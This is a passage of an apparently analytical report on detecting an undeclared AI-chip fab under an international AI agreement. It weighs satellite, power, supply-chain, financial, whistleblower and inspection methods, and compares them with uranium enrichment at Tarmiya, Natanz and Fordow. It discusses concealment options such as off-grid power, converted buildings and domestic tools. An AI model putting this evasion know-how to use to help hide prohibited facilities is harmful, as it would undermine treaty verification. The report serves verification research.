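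Imprinting could even reduce the number of working dies. At 0.03 defects per square centimetre, five imprinted layers would spoil 72 per cent of field-sized dies. If the rest of the process had a yield of 20 to 50 per cent, the small fab would make 40,000 to 100,000 working dies a year, compared with 144,000 to 360,000 if it used DUV for everything at the same yield. Electron-beam cuts would avoid contact damage, and using nine fast writers could be feasible, but no Chinese group has publicly shown a writer with both the necessary speed and overlay.

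For the small fab, multi-patterning with DUV alone is the most practical way to do without EUV at present. SMIC has sold chips made this way since 2022. Its newest process, N+3, makes Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor without EUV, according to Tom's Hardware. China is also beginning to build its own DUV scanners. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) says the Shanghai company Aishengna has delivered its first five immersion systems. These are for testing on production lines, and nobody has published their speed or overlay.

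Aishengna reportedly plans to build about 20 more machines in 2027. If they work, one could equip the small reference fab, and ASML would have no record of the delivery. Japanese companies might have a partial record, because they still make many of the critical components.

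## How inspectors and intelligence agencies would search for an undeclared fab

ASML would have nothing to report about a fab that uses home-made lithography tools, so other states would have to find it another way. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* suggests that states use their own satellites and other intelligence tools to look for secret construction, monitor what fab suppliers sell, and settle suspicions about particular sites through challenge inspections. These are short-notice visits that the host has agreed in advance to accept. Interviews and tips could support all three measures.

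Later proposals add other sources of information, but they differ in which ones they use. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements. Six include satellite surveillance, five protect whistleblowers, and four use interviews or other human intelligence. Only two use financial intelligence, and only two monitor where researchers work. Most of these measures are meant to find hidden chips and data centres, so how well they would find a hidden fab has to be assessed separately.

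### Satellite and thermal images

A search would probably begin with satellites, because they can photograph a country without its permission. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, analysts can see fences, vehicles, substations, cooling towers and rows of backup generators when each pixel covers 50 centimetres or less. These images cost about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. China's cities have roughly 60,000 square kilometres of built-up land, so photographing all of it once would cost about $1 million at the lowest price. Any large government could afford that every month, but most of the expense would come from identifying the buildings.

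A large building with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. The Federation applies this rule to data centres, and it also works for fabs. But a lack of visible equipment does not rule out a fab, because water-cooled chillers usually stand indoors, and in hot countries substations sometimes do too. The Federation wrote its guidance for data centres of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, and warns that smaller ones may occupy existing buildings and lack clear signs. The large reference fab, at 100 to 200 megawatts, is big enough for the guidance to apply, but the small one, at 10 to 30, is not. If the small fab's owners converted an old factory, there would be no new foundations to photograph, and watching for construction would reveal little except deliveries.

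Thermal images are of limited use. A small fab that gives off 20 megawatts from a 2.5-hectare site releases 800 watts per square metre, a little less than the midday sun delivers. That would be conspicuous at night if the heat left through the roof, but cooling towers carry most of it away in moist air. Landsat's free thermal images have pixels about 100 metres wide, so the whole site would fill only two or three of them. In cold regions, a roof where snow never settles also suggests heat inside. Analysts could not use any of these signs to tell a fab from a data centre or a metal foundry.

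Drones and aircraft can resolve centimetre-scale details and view a building from the side, but they need access to the airspace, which a state hiding a fab would refuse.

The type of lithography rarely changes how a fab looks in satellite images. The exceptions are a storage ring's tunnel, which is visible during construction, and the extra floor space that a large fab would need if it used weak EUV scanners or electron-beam writers.

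### What searches for data centres have found

No one seems to have published a test of how well analysts find hidden fabs, so the nearest evidence comes from data centres. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer released a program for recognising data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that, which drew 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts.

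Four misses are a small sample, since a program that could find half of all small sites would still miss four in a row one time in 16. Koopmanschap and Barten also caution that their 10-megawatt limit rests on this single analysis and assumes owners are not trying to hide their sites. They think even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could escape detection if their owners actively concealed them.

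The small reference fab draws at least 10 megawatts, so it appears to be large enough to detect. The comparison with data centres is only partly valid, because a data centre is recognisable by cooling equipment that is too large for its building. A 10-megawatt data centre uses about 5 kilowatts per square metre of floor. The small fab would use between 1.7 and 3.3 kilowatts per square metre if its building were twice the size of its cleanroom, as Micron's are. That is still high, but factories that make display panels or solar cells also have a lot of cooling equipment for their size.

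A program that searched for fabs would also have few examples to learn from. Scher and Thiergart put the number of fabs necessary for AI chips at fewer than 20, whereas there are thousands of data centres. Nearly all of these fabs are much bigger than the small reference fab, and their owners advertise them.

Searches of public records have a similar weakness. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) collected public data on more than 500 machines and estimates that they hold only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 78 per cent of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, but located the buildings for only 15 per cent. Epoch AI's search covered only large sites, so a more thorough one would do better. Even so, it seems much easier to learn from sales records who has the hardware than where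 it is. At Guanlan, by contrast, reporters knew where the buildings were but could not establish who ran them.

### Electricity records

A fab uses electricity at a steady rate, unlike most offices and shops. Checking this requires the electricity company's records, which the host country would have to share or someone would have to obtain secretly.

Many other sites have the same pattern. Koopmanschap and Barten list smelters, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospitals and cryptocurrency mines. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each.

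A rough estimate suggests that far fewer sites in China would match the power draw of a large fab than that of a small one. Chinese industry used about 6.4 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2024, an average of 730 gigawatts. If a tenth of that went to sites that draw around 20 megawatts, there would be about 3,600 of them. If another tenth went to sites that draw around 150 megawatts, there would be about 500.

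Combining electricity records with satellite images would shorten the list. If images let analysts rule out 95 per cent of the 3,600 sites, 180 would remain, few enough to investigate individually. Both percentages are guesses, and the method fails if the fab is missing from the electricity records. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state could fairly easily generate power off the grid. Scher and Thiergart point out that naval reactors produce tens to low hundreds of megawatts, and the small fab would need only 10 to 30 megawatts. An ordinary gas turbine would be enough, though it would need fuel and give off extra heat.

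Home-made lithography barely affects this method at a small fab, because the choice of light source changes the load by only a few megawatts.

Instruments near the site could pick up vibration from pumps and compressors. Koopmanschap and Barten regard such sensors as a way to confirm a suspicion, because the sensors have to be close to the target. Fabs are also hard to detect this way because they already isolate their heavy machinery to keep vibration from blurring the patterns on the wafers.

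### Tools, materials and money

Supplier monitoring loses the most effectiveness when a state makes its own tools. Chinese scanner makers know where their machines went, as foreign ones do, but they answer to the government that may be hiding the fab. According to American Affairs, Chinese chipmakers are likely to face strong pressure to use more domestic tools in commercial production. That would probably shrink the share of machines that foreign companies can account for.

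An agreement that covered Chinese toolmakers could restore some of this information. Scher and Thiergart propose a register of the main companies in the chip supply chain, with documents that record components as they pass from one company to the next. Inspectors could then compare the number of machines a toolmaker has shipped with the number in declared fabs.

An undeclared fab would stand out more in that comparison than its small output suggests. Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC's capacity for advanced chips would grow by 20,000 wafers a month in 2027, which would take roughly 700 to 2,000 machines. The small reference fab would equal only 5 per cent of that growth in capacity, but it needs the full set of about 150 machines, or between 8 and 20 per cent as many as SMIC's expansion. An auditor might overlook a 5 per cent gap but would have a better chance of noticing this larger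 one, unless the state spread the purchases over several years or made the machines in an undeclared factory.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China through 2025 despite export controls, with a median estimate of 660,000. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, less than half of the median. Chipmaking machines are harder to smuggle than chips because they weigh tonnes and need installers and spare parts, but second-hand machines still reached the Shenzhen prototype through intermediaries.

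#### Materials that every fab needs

Changing the lithography does not change most of a fab's other needs. The table estimates these for the small fab, assuming 80 lithography passes with 2 millilitres of resist each, gas stores in proportion to Micron's, and yields of 20 to 50 per cent.

| Input | Small reference fab's need | Other users or makers |
|---|---|---|
| Blank wafers | 1,000 a month, plus test wafers | Every modern fab; the small fab would use about one wafer in 10,000 |
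| Resist | About 160 litres a month | Every fab; EUV resist has few buyers |
| Toxic process gases | Under 1 tonne in store | Solar-cell and display factories |
| High-bandwidth memory | 0.6–1.4 million stacks a year | Makers of AI processors |
| Advanced packaging | 200–500 processors a day | Makers of AI processors |

The fab's orders for wafers and gases would not stand out among those of other customers. Tracking resist is more promising, because Japanese companies make most of the advanced kinds and it spoils within months, so the fab could not keep a large stockpile. A fab that printed 20 layers with EUV would need some 40 litres of EUV resist a month, whatever its light source. Research laboratories also use EUV resist, but mostly in smaller amounts. An imprint or electron-beam fab would need different resists for those layers, and a DUV fab would buy the same resists as dozens of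 ordinary plants.

Scher and Thiergart rate tracking raw materials and components as only moderately feasible, partly because the materials may not be specific enough to AI. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) and packaging are much more specific to AI. Koopmanschap and Barten base their confidence in supply-chain monitoring partly on how few companies make HBM and on TSMC's dominance in packaging. That described Nvidia's suppliers fairly well, but China is building alternatives. *China aims to triple AI chip output* (Tomás, 2025) cites progress by Chinese companies on HBM3, an earlier generation of HBM.

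Even a domestic supply would be hard to divert unnoticed. The Institute for Progress reports that Chinese technology companies repeatedly call the shortage of AI chips their greatest bottleneck. If a memory maker sent a million stacks to a secret customer, declared chipmakers would run short and want to know why.

#### The money

Scher and Thiergart consider financial intelligence highly feasible within a year, because covert projects are expensive and might leave a trail of payments. If the small fab's 150 machines cost $5 million to $10 million each, the total would be $750 million to $1.5 billion. That is at most about 3 per cent of the nearly $50 billion that Chinese fabs spent on equipment in 2024.

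Dollar payments to foreign suppliers usually pass through banks that the United States can question, but yuan payments between Chinese state-owned companies do not. Domestically made tools therefore weaken financial intelligence for the same reason they weaken sales records. To trace these payments, a foreign agency would need access to Chinese banking data or an informant in a company's accounts department.

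### People

Every fab needs engineers who know what it makes. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective, and suggest that international rules backed by such programmes may be enough to detect unregistered chip plants. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says whistleblowers could help even when a violator splits its computers across small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten are less optimistic about small sites, because these employ fewer people and leave fewer traces.

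The leak from the Shenzhen prototype gives a rough way to compare fabs with data centres. It implies a rate of one leak per 600 person-years or one per 18,000, depending on how many people knew about the programme. Over three years, a fab with 300 informed employees would have a 78 per cent chance of a leak at the higher rate and a 5 per cent chance at the lower one. For a hidden data centre with 20 staff, the chances would be 10 and 0.3 per cent. The fab is therefore roughly ten times as likely to leak, but the true leak rate is unknown, so it is unclear whether the fab is likely to be caught.

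A whistleblower programme aims to raise that rate by offering protection or a reward. It needs a safe way for employees to make contact, and it may need to get them and their families out of the country. A promise of legal protection gives little assurance if the government that signed the agreement also runs the fab. Interviews have a similar problem unless inspectors can choose whom to question and speak to them alone. A tip may also be mistaken or malicious, and an accused state can dismiss it as disinformation.

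Scher and Thiergart also propose keeping track of the hundreds to thousands of experts who know enough to contribute to frontier AI, chip design or chip fabrication. The type of lithography matters more for this method than for any of the others. Accelerator physicists and EUV optics specialists are few enough to track, but China's chip companies employ tens of thousands of people who can run a DUV process, and a hundred of them could change jobs without attracting attention.

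### On-site inspection

An inspector who gets inside a working fab will recognise it at once, because display and solar-cell factories do not process 300-millimetre silicon wafers. The inspector can tell an AI processor from a car chip by measuring the finest lines on a wafer with an electron microscope.

A fab also cannot be moved before inspectors arrive. Under the IAEA's stronger agreements, known as Additional Protocols, inspectors can visit certain sites on 24 hours' notice. A few hundred AI chips could easily be loaded onto a lorry in that time, but 150 machines connected to gas, water and exhaust pipes could not be removed, and the ducts and chemical residues would remain anyway. Challenge inspections should therefore work better against fabs than against small data centres, and they work whatever lithography the fab uses.

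The hard part for inspectors is getting into a suspected site. Even without an Additional Protocol, the IAEA may request a special inspection of a suspicious site, but *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* finds that in practice it does so only with credible evidence of a violation. The agency did not carry one out in Syria even after Israel bombed the suspected reactor there.

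That evidence has usually come from intelligence agencies. The IAEA has investigated sites that turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities in four countries. Its investigations in Syria, North Korea and Iran began mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it was using exceptional powers that followed the country's defeat in the Gulf War. The IAEA's ordinary procedures did not lead it to the site in any of the four countries. The sample is small, and nearly all the cases come from states without an Additional Protocol. Still, they suggest that inspectors are much better at confirming suspicions about a site than at identifying suspicious sites themselves.

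Questioning a state can help inspectors even when it lies, because they can check its answers against other evidence. Syria told the IAEA that some suspicious material was for shielding radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration. Iran said there had been no activity at a site during a period when commercial satellite images showed some. A government that described its fab as a solar-cell factory would have to explain where the solar cells went.

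At the IAEA's rate of about 2,900 inspections a year, visiting the 180 sites left in the electricity example would take three or four weeks, so the number of visits is unlikely to limit the search. Getting access may be harder, because some of the sites would belong to armed forces and others to companies with valuable trade secrets. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects a mixture of technical and political barriers to verifying some AI activities, and argues that research and policy work done now could reduce the costs and security concerns.

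A state might also put a small production line inside a large declared fab, where neither satellites nor electricity records would reveal it. Inspectors would have a better chance there, because they would already have the right to enter. They could look for secret rooms by comparing the building with its plans, count the machines, and monitor what enters and leaves the site.

### Is a covert fab feasible?

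The disagreement over feasibility is partly about how many chips a violator needs. Huawei's two-die Ascend 910C processor has about 80 per cent of an H100's computing speed on paper. Making these processors at yields of 20 to 50 per cent, the small reference fab would produce the equivalent of 58,000 to 144,000 H100s a year, provided it could get the memory. The fab would take one to two months to equip a cluster of 10,000 H100 equivalents, and less than three hours to exceed the limit of 16 in the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted.

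Koopmanschap and Barten think covert fabs for frontier AI chips are too large and complex to build today, but they expect this to change as the amount of computing power that an agreement has to control falls. They are probably right about the most advanced chips today. Their view is harder to defend for a 7-nanometre DUV fab in China, where SMIC already runs such a process. The small reference fab is small enough for a state to hide. Its complexity is a more serious obstacle, but mainly for countries without an advanced chipmaker to borrow engineers from.

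The prediction that covert fabs will become easier also has a limit. A data centre that shrinks from 10,000 chips to 100 can fit in a shipping container, but a fab would need nearly the full set of machines even at 100 wafers a month. Its floor area and power draw would therefore stop falling at roughly the level of the small reference fab. Lower thresholds make a small fab's output more dangerous but do little to make the fab harder to find.

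Koopmanschap and Barten also argue that, at any given threshold, hidden fabs will remain easier to detect than hidden data centres. The power figures largely support this. At about 1 kilowatt per processor, each year's output from the small fab would need 72 to 180 megawatts to run, several times what the fab itself draws. A single data centre of that size should be detectable. If the state instead spread the processors over 1-megawatt sites, it would need 72 to 180 new sites every year. Each would be hard to find, but finding one would reveal chips that no declared fab had made, which is good evidence of an undeclared fab.

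Scher and Thiergart say that covertly building a chip supply chain appears very difficult. That is convincing for a whole chain, with its own factories for wafers, resists, gases, tools and memory, but a single hidden fab could buy most of its materials from the declared industry, in quantities too small to notice. Its main difficulty would be obtaining machines, memory and packaging, so whether the judgement holds for such a fab depends on how closely an agreement monitors those three. Scher and Thiergart also warn that superintelligent AI might invent new ways of making advanced chips, which would get around the monitoring of today's supply chain.

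#### Plan A

The most detailed scenario for an agreement between the United States and China is *AI 2040*, known as Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. Under Plan A, the two countries move their AI chips into data centres that both can audit, and place auditors in chip factories to make sure new chips go there too. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports that the group expects verifiers to find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. It calculates that a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the other 1.5 per cent.

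In a reply to a reader under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a member of the project estimated that a covert programme would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading laboratories had before the deal, even if the state had prepared well by diverting chips in advance. The member put the chance of such a programme reaching AI better than top human experts before 2040 without being caught at around 10 per cent. The project put the chance of the deal collapsing or seriously weakening by then at about 50 per cent.

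These estimates depend on the hidden stock staying small. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 2 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, so a hidden share of 1.5 per cent would be 30,000. The small reference fab could make that many in about three to six months. If China's stock were ten times larger when the agreement began, the fab would take two to five years to match the hidden share, still well within Plan A's decade. Auditors in chip factories would not prevent this, because they can only work in factories they know about.

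A hidden fab would also replace chips as they wore out. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued for dismantling the chip supply chain altogether, because fabs and EUV machines are physical objects and easier to police than algorithms. The commenter added that AI chips mostly fail after about five years, so a covert project with no new supply would gradually run out of working chips. If chips last five years, the small fab could keep between 290,000 and 720,000 H100 equivalents in service for as long as it ran.

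The same reader thought it more than 70 per cent likely that espionage would expose a covert project. That was a guess about hidden AI projects in general, but it is close to the estimate for a fab with 300 informed employees at the higher of the two Shenzhen rates, which is a 78 per cent chance of a leak over three years. At the lower rate, the same fab would have only a 15 per cent chance of a leak over ten years.

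## What uranium enrichment shows about unconventional technology and concealment

Nobody has yet had to search for a fab banned by treaty, so evidence on how a change of technology affects concealment must come from other fields. Uranium enrichment is the best-documented case. Since the 1940s, states have adopted one method that made enrichment plants much smaller, and Iraq has revived another that made them larger.

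### Three ways to enrich uranium

Natural uranium contains only 0.71 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Most power reactors need 2 to 5 per cent uranium-235, according to *Uranium Enrichment Plant Characteristics* (Whitaker, 2019), a training manual for inspectors. Bombs typically use about 90 per cent. The two isotopes are almost identical chemically, so a plant has to separate them by their small difference in mass.

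The separative work unit (SWU) measures how much separation a plant does, based on the amounts and concentrations of the uranium entering and leaving it. Producing 1 kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 per cent takes 193 SWU, according to *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms as enough for a bomb, and producing that much takes about 4,800 SWU.

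In gaseous diffusion, pumps force a uranium gas through a porous barrier, and the lighter molecules pass slightly more often. A gas centrifuge spins the same gas so fast that the heavier molecules collect near the wall. Electromagnetic separation uses machines called calutrons, which accelerate uranium ions through a magnetic field that bends the path of the lighter ones more sharply.

One pass is rarely enough, so plants connect many stages in a series:

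number of stages ≈ 2 × ln(R₁ / R₂) / ln α

R₁ and R₂ are the ratios of uranium-235 to uranium-238 in the plant's product and in its waste. The separation factor α compares the same ratio in the two streams that leave a stage. For a 90 per cent product and 0.3 per cent waste, R₁ is 9 and R₂ is 0.003. Diffusion has an α of about 1.0043, so it needs 3,700 stages. Good centrifuges have an α of 1.5 and need about 40 stages.

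| | Gaseous diffusion | Gas centrifuge | Calutron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, kilowatt-hours per SWU | 2,500 | 100–200 | 20,000–30,000 |
| Stages to reach 90 per cent | 3,500–4,000 | 40–90 | 2–3 |
| Average power for 25 kg a year, megawatts | 1.4 | 0.06–0.2 | 11–17 |
| Example of a building | 18 hectares (Oak Ridge, 1945) | 500 m² (1,000 machines) | 9,600 m² (Iraq's main hall) |
| Distinctive purchases | Porous barriers, corrosion-resistant compressors | High-strength rotors, special bearings, frequency converters | Very large magnets, high-voltage power supplies |

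The calutron electricity figures come from American machines of the 1940s, and the Office of Technology Assessment notes that much-improved ones might need only 3,000 to 4,000 kilowatt-hours per SWU. The buildings also differ in output, since the diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made far more than one bomb's worth of uranium a year. But a diffusion plant needs thousands of stages even for a small output, just as the small reference fab needs about 150 machines even if it starts very few wafers.

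### How centrifuges made plants harder to see

At its wartime peak, the Oak Ridge plant employed about 12,000 people and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit, according to the physicist R. Scott Kemp, quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025). By the 1960s, he writes, a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that fit in a school cafeteria, ran on a single diesel generator and made enough enriched uranium for one bomb a year.

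*Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant* (Habib, 2007) describes a plant with 1,000 centrifuges of a Pakistani design, which would draw about 200 kilowatts, a fiftieth of the small reference fab's minimum. The plant would also release almost no uranium, because the gas inside is below atmospheric pressure, so any leak draws air in. Habib calculated that a sensor could detect the magnetic field of the motors at a distance of 1 to 2 kilometres if they had no metal casing, and about 100 metres if they had an aluminium casing 10 millimetres thick.

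*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) concludes that centrifuges make a secret programme "enormously difficult" to detect, and that nearly all states could build basic ones without foreign help. An earlier paper, *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols* (Kemp, 2008), proposed looking instead for the chemical plants that turn uranium into gas for the centrifuges, because those plants may release particles that air samplers can catch.

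### Why Iraq chose calutrons

Iraq began a secret enrichment programme after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. The programme's technical leader, Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, had trained in high-energy physics and worked with accelerators and magnets in Europe. He recommended calutrons, which the United States had used to enrich the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb and abandoned once its diffusion plants worked.

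Calutrons are bulky, waste electricity and need constant maintenance, but they suited Iraq. The United States had declassified the design decades earlier, and Iraq had cheap hydroelectric power that was unused much of the time. The main parts were also missing from export-control lists, according to *EMIS Procurement*, a history by the Institute for Science and International Security published in Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks. Iraqi officials told inspectors that they had rejected diffusion partly because buying the equipment would attract attention, according to *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* by Davis and Kay, two of those inspectors.

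A calutron needs much less precision than chipmaking does. The radius of an ion's path grows with the square root of the ion's mass, and the two isotopes differ in mass by 1.3 per cent. In Iraq's larger machines, which had a radius of 1.2 metres, the two beams would be about 15 millimetres apart after half a circle, which is far enough for separate collectors. The hard part is producing a strong beam that does not spread. Iraqi engineers raised the current of their ion sources from 0.5 to 150 milliamperes and added computer controls to keep the machines running more of the time.

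### The plant at Tarmiya

The main plant stood at Tarmiya, on the Tigris 45 kilometres north of Baghdad. Its largest hall measured 80 by 120 metres, two to three times the area of the small reference fab's cleanroom, and had room for 70 large calutrons. A smaller building would have held 20 more for the final enrichment. Davis and Kay put the cost of the site at $2 billion to $3 billion. Iraq was also building a copy at Ash Sharqat, in the north.

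Two buildings beside the main hall contained about 130 transformers of 1 megawatt each. Davis and Kay put the capacity of the site's substation at 175 megawatts, and the Office of Technology Assessment puts it at 150, so the plant could have drawn as much power as the large reference fab. But it might have needed far less. Davis and Kay estimate a planned output of 15 to 30 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, which at the American wartime rate would take an average of 7 to 20 megawatts.

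The magnets alone required about 10,000 tonnes of soft iron. European foundries supplied 3,600 tonnes of it as rough castings, which Iraq finished at home. A Finnish company supplied most of the 600 tonnes of special copper conductor that Iraq ordered for the plant's calutrons. Iraqi officials worried that the unusual order would expose the program, but the supplier apparently never became suspicious.

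### Why nobody recognised it

Analysts noticed Tarmiya during the Gulf War in early 1991, but thought it might be a centrifuge plant or a missile factory. Davis and Kay call the failure to consider calutrons a major error by intelligence agencies, the IAEA and independent experts. Some experts still found the use of calutrons hard to believe after inspectors had begun to uncover the programme.

In *Iraq's calutrons*, the physicist Gsponer (2001) writes that he concluded in 1979 that Iraq intended to use the method. His claim is hard to assess because he did not write a report on this until 1995, and Iraq's own account dates the decision to 1981.

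Inspectors had little chance of finding the programme through routine visits. They went twice a year to Tuwaitha, the research centre where Iraq developed its calutrons, but the declared facilities they checked took up little more than a quarter of the site (Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*). The IAEA could have requested a special inspection elsewhere but never did, and no government asked it to or gave it evidence that would have justified one.

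Tarmiya also looked less important than it was. It had neither air defences nor multiple fences, because it lay inside a large military exclusion zone, and its power came through an underground cable. The Yugoslav state company that designed and built it believed the halls were for making heavy military equipment. Its staff guessed that a Western European firm was providing the technology, and they could not enter the buildings after Iraq took them over.

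Politics probably also contributed. The United States had leaned towards Iraq in its war with Iran, and Davis and Kay suggest that this may have made concealment easier for Iraq. With so many causes, it is impossible to say how much of the failure was due to analysts having the wrong technology in mind. But they misidentified a site they had already noticed, which suggests that this contributed.

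Tarmiya never reached full production. Only eight of its 70 large calutrons were running when the bombing began, so the plant was still giving off far less heat than planned. The Office of Technology Assessment thinks the planned heat output might well have been observable. Iraq hid several years of construction and about a year of start-up, which is easier than hiding a plant in full operation.

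### How inspectors worked it out

The first clue came by accident early in the war, when an American aircraft diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at the largest building and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people removing equipment from it. Coalition aircraft later destroyed the site and the identical buildings at Ash Sharqat.

IAEA inspectors reached Tarmiya in May 1991. Iraq said the site had made transformers, but this did not explain its enormous power supply or its rows of identical electrical cabinets. Veterans of the American wartime calutron programme then studied the inspectors' photographs. While the inspectors were in Iraq, a defector left the country and said he had worked as an electrical engineer on a huge calutron project.

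Reconnaissance images also showed Iraqis digging up large metal discs near Tuwaitha as soon as the inspectors had gone. On 23 June, guards at a military camp turned away a second team that had come to see the equipment. When the team got in three days later, the camp was empty. On 28 June the inspectors arrived at another camp without warning. From a water tower they saw about 100 lorries leaving by the back. Colleagues drove after the convoy and photographed the magnets under fire from Iraqi security men.

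Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme on 7 July, less than eight weeks after the first inspection began. It also declared nearly 400 tonnes of previously unreported uranium. The inspectors got these results quickly, but with powers that Iraq accepted only because it had lost a war. They learned as much from Iraq's attempts to move the evidence as from the buildings. A fab's machines are harder to move, and its owners would have less reason to panic if inspectors had to negotiate for access.

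### Natanz and Fordow

Centrifuge plants are much less visible than Tarmiya, yet other states have found some. Habib notes that 1-metre-resolution satellite images can show useful details of a centrifuge plant, but someone first has to know roughly where it is. For Natanz, that information came from an Iranian opposition group, which publicly exposed the plant in 2002.

Natanz was designed for tens of thousands of centrifuges, so Iran's second enrichment plant, Fordow, is a better example of a small plant. It lies inside a mountain near Qom and has room for about 3,000 centrifuges. At 200 watts each, they would need only 600 kilowatts. In September 2009, before the plant had enriched any uranium, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that Iran was building it. Iran had told the IAEA about the plant a few days earlier. The three governments said their intelligence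 agencies had been watching the site for years, but did not fully explain how they had found it.

Both plants were discovered even though the finished machines would have used little power and released almost nothing. These cases can't be used to estimate how often such plants escape detection, because undiscovered plants aren't in the record.

### What this means for unconventional fabs

Iraq accepted a larger plant that used more power in exchange for purchases that attracted less attention. Calutrons used eight to twelve times as much electricity per separative work unit (SWU) as gaseous diffusion. A state that used an accelerator as its fab's EUV light source would be making a similar trade. The fab would have an unusual installation, but it would not need a light source from ASML, and most of the accelerator's parts could pass as equipment for civilian research.

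Thorne, a former IAEA inspector, points out that computers and modern accelerator technology could transform a supposedly obsolete process if economy is not the main goal. He therefore warns against dismissing a process because it makes no economic sense. Analysts dismissed calutrons for that reason, and they might dismiss a small fab of this kind for the same reason.

Accelerators are unlikely to surprise analysts today, though, because Chinese newspapers and websites have discussed them as light sources for chipmaking since 2023. Analysts are more likely to overlook old, wasteful technology, such as DUV multi-patterning in a small fab that throws away four out of five chips.

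Switching from diffusion to centrifuges cut the electricity used per SWU by a factor of 12 to 25. No new form of lithography could cut a fab's electricity use that much, because EUV scanners account for only a small share of it. A state would need a new way of making the whole chip to achieve a comparable reduction.

Kemp's idea of looking for the plants that supply the centrifuges also applies to hidden chip fabs. The plants to watch would be those that make high-bandwidth memory.

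### Where the comparison breaks down

#### More steps and more suppliers

An enrichment plant repeats one operation on one material. Tarmiya needed 90 calutrons of two sizes, and Iraq could copy most of the parts. A fab puts each wafer through far more steps, on many kinds of machines, so it depends on more suppliers and more kinds of specialists, any of whom might reveal it.

Iraq's record is a warning against relying on leaks. Davis and Kay put the programme's staff at 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. If the programme had an average of half that many scientists over the ten years to 1991, they worked 35,000 person-years, and the only leak known to have helped inspectors identify the calutrons was the defector's. At that rate, a fab with 300 informed employees would have about one leak every 117 years, which is less often than the lower of the two rates estimated from the Shenzhen prototype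 implies. The rate might be higher elsewhere, because many of the scientists may have known only their own part of the work and Saddam Hussein's government punished disloyalty brutally. Intelligence agencies may also have received tips that they ignored or never disclosed.

#### Years of operation

At its planned output, Tarmiya would have made enough enriched uranium for one or two bombs a year. Enriched uranium keeps indefinitely, so Iraq could have run the plant for a few years and then shut it down. AI chips wear out and fall behind newer ones, so a hidden fab has to keep running and improving its process. That gives other states more time to find it, but the time could still be short because even the small reference fab could equip a large cluster within months.

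#### Nothing nuclear to sample

Uranium with an altered share of uranium-235 is close to proof that someone has enriched it, and the Office of Technology Assessment considers such traces in soil or water a very important sign. A fab releases nothing so distinctive. This difference matters less at a distance, since centrifuges leak almost nothing and Iraq installed elaborate filters at Tarmiya. Inside a fab, inspectors would not need such traces. The difference matters most just outside the fence, where a soil sample might be enough to identify an enrichment plant but not a fab.

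#### A different kind of country

Iraq imported much of what it needed and had few industrial sites as large as Tarmiya, so the plant should have stood out. China makes many of its own tools and has far more large industrial sites, so foreign analysts looking for a hidden fab there would have fewer trade records to work with and many more similar sites to rule out.

Inspectors under an AI agreement would also start with better rules and more experience. The IAEA inspected Tuwaitha for years without finding Iraq's calutrons, and their eventual discovery led states to strengthen nuclear inspections considerably. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* finds no known major failure of the strongest system now in wide use, although there may be failures that nobody has discovered. An AI agreement could include rights to visit undeclared sites from the beginning.
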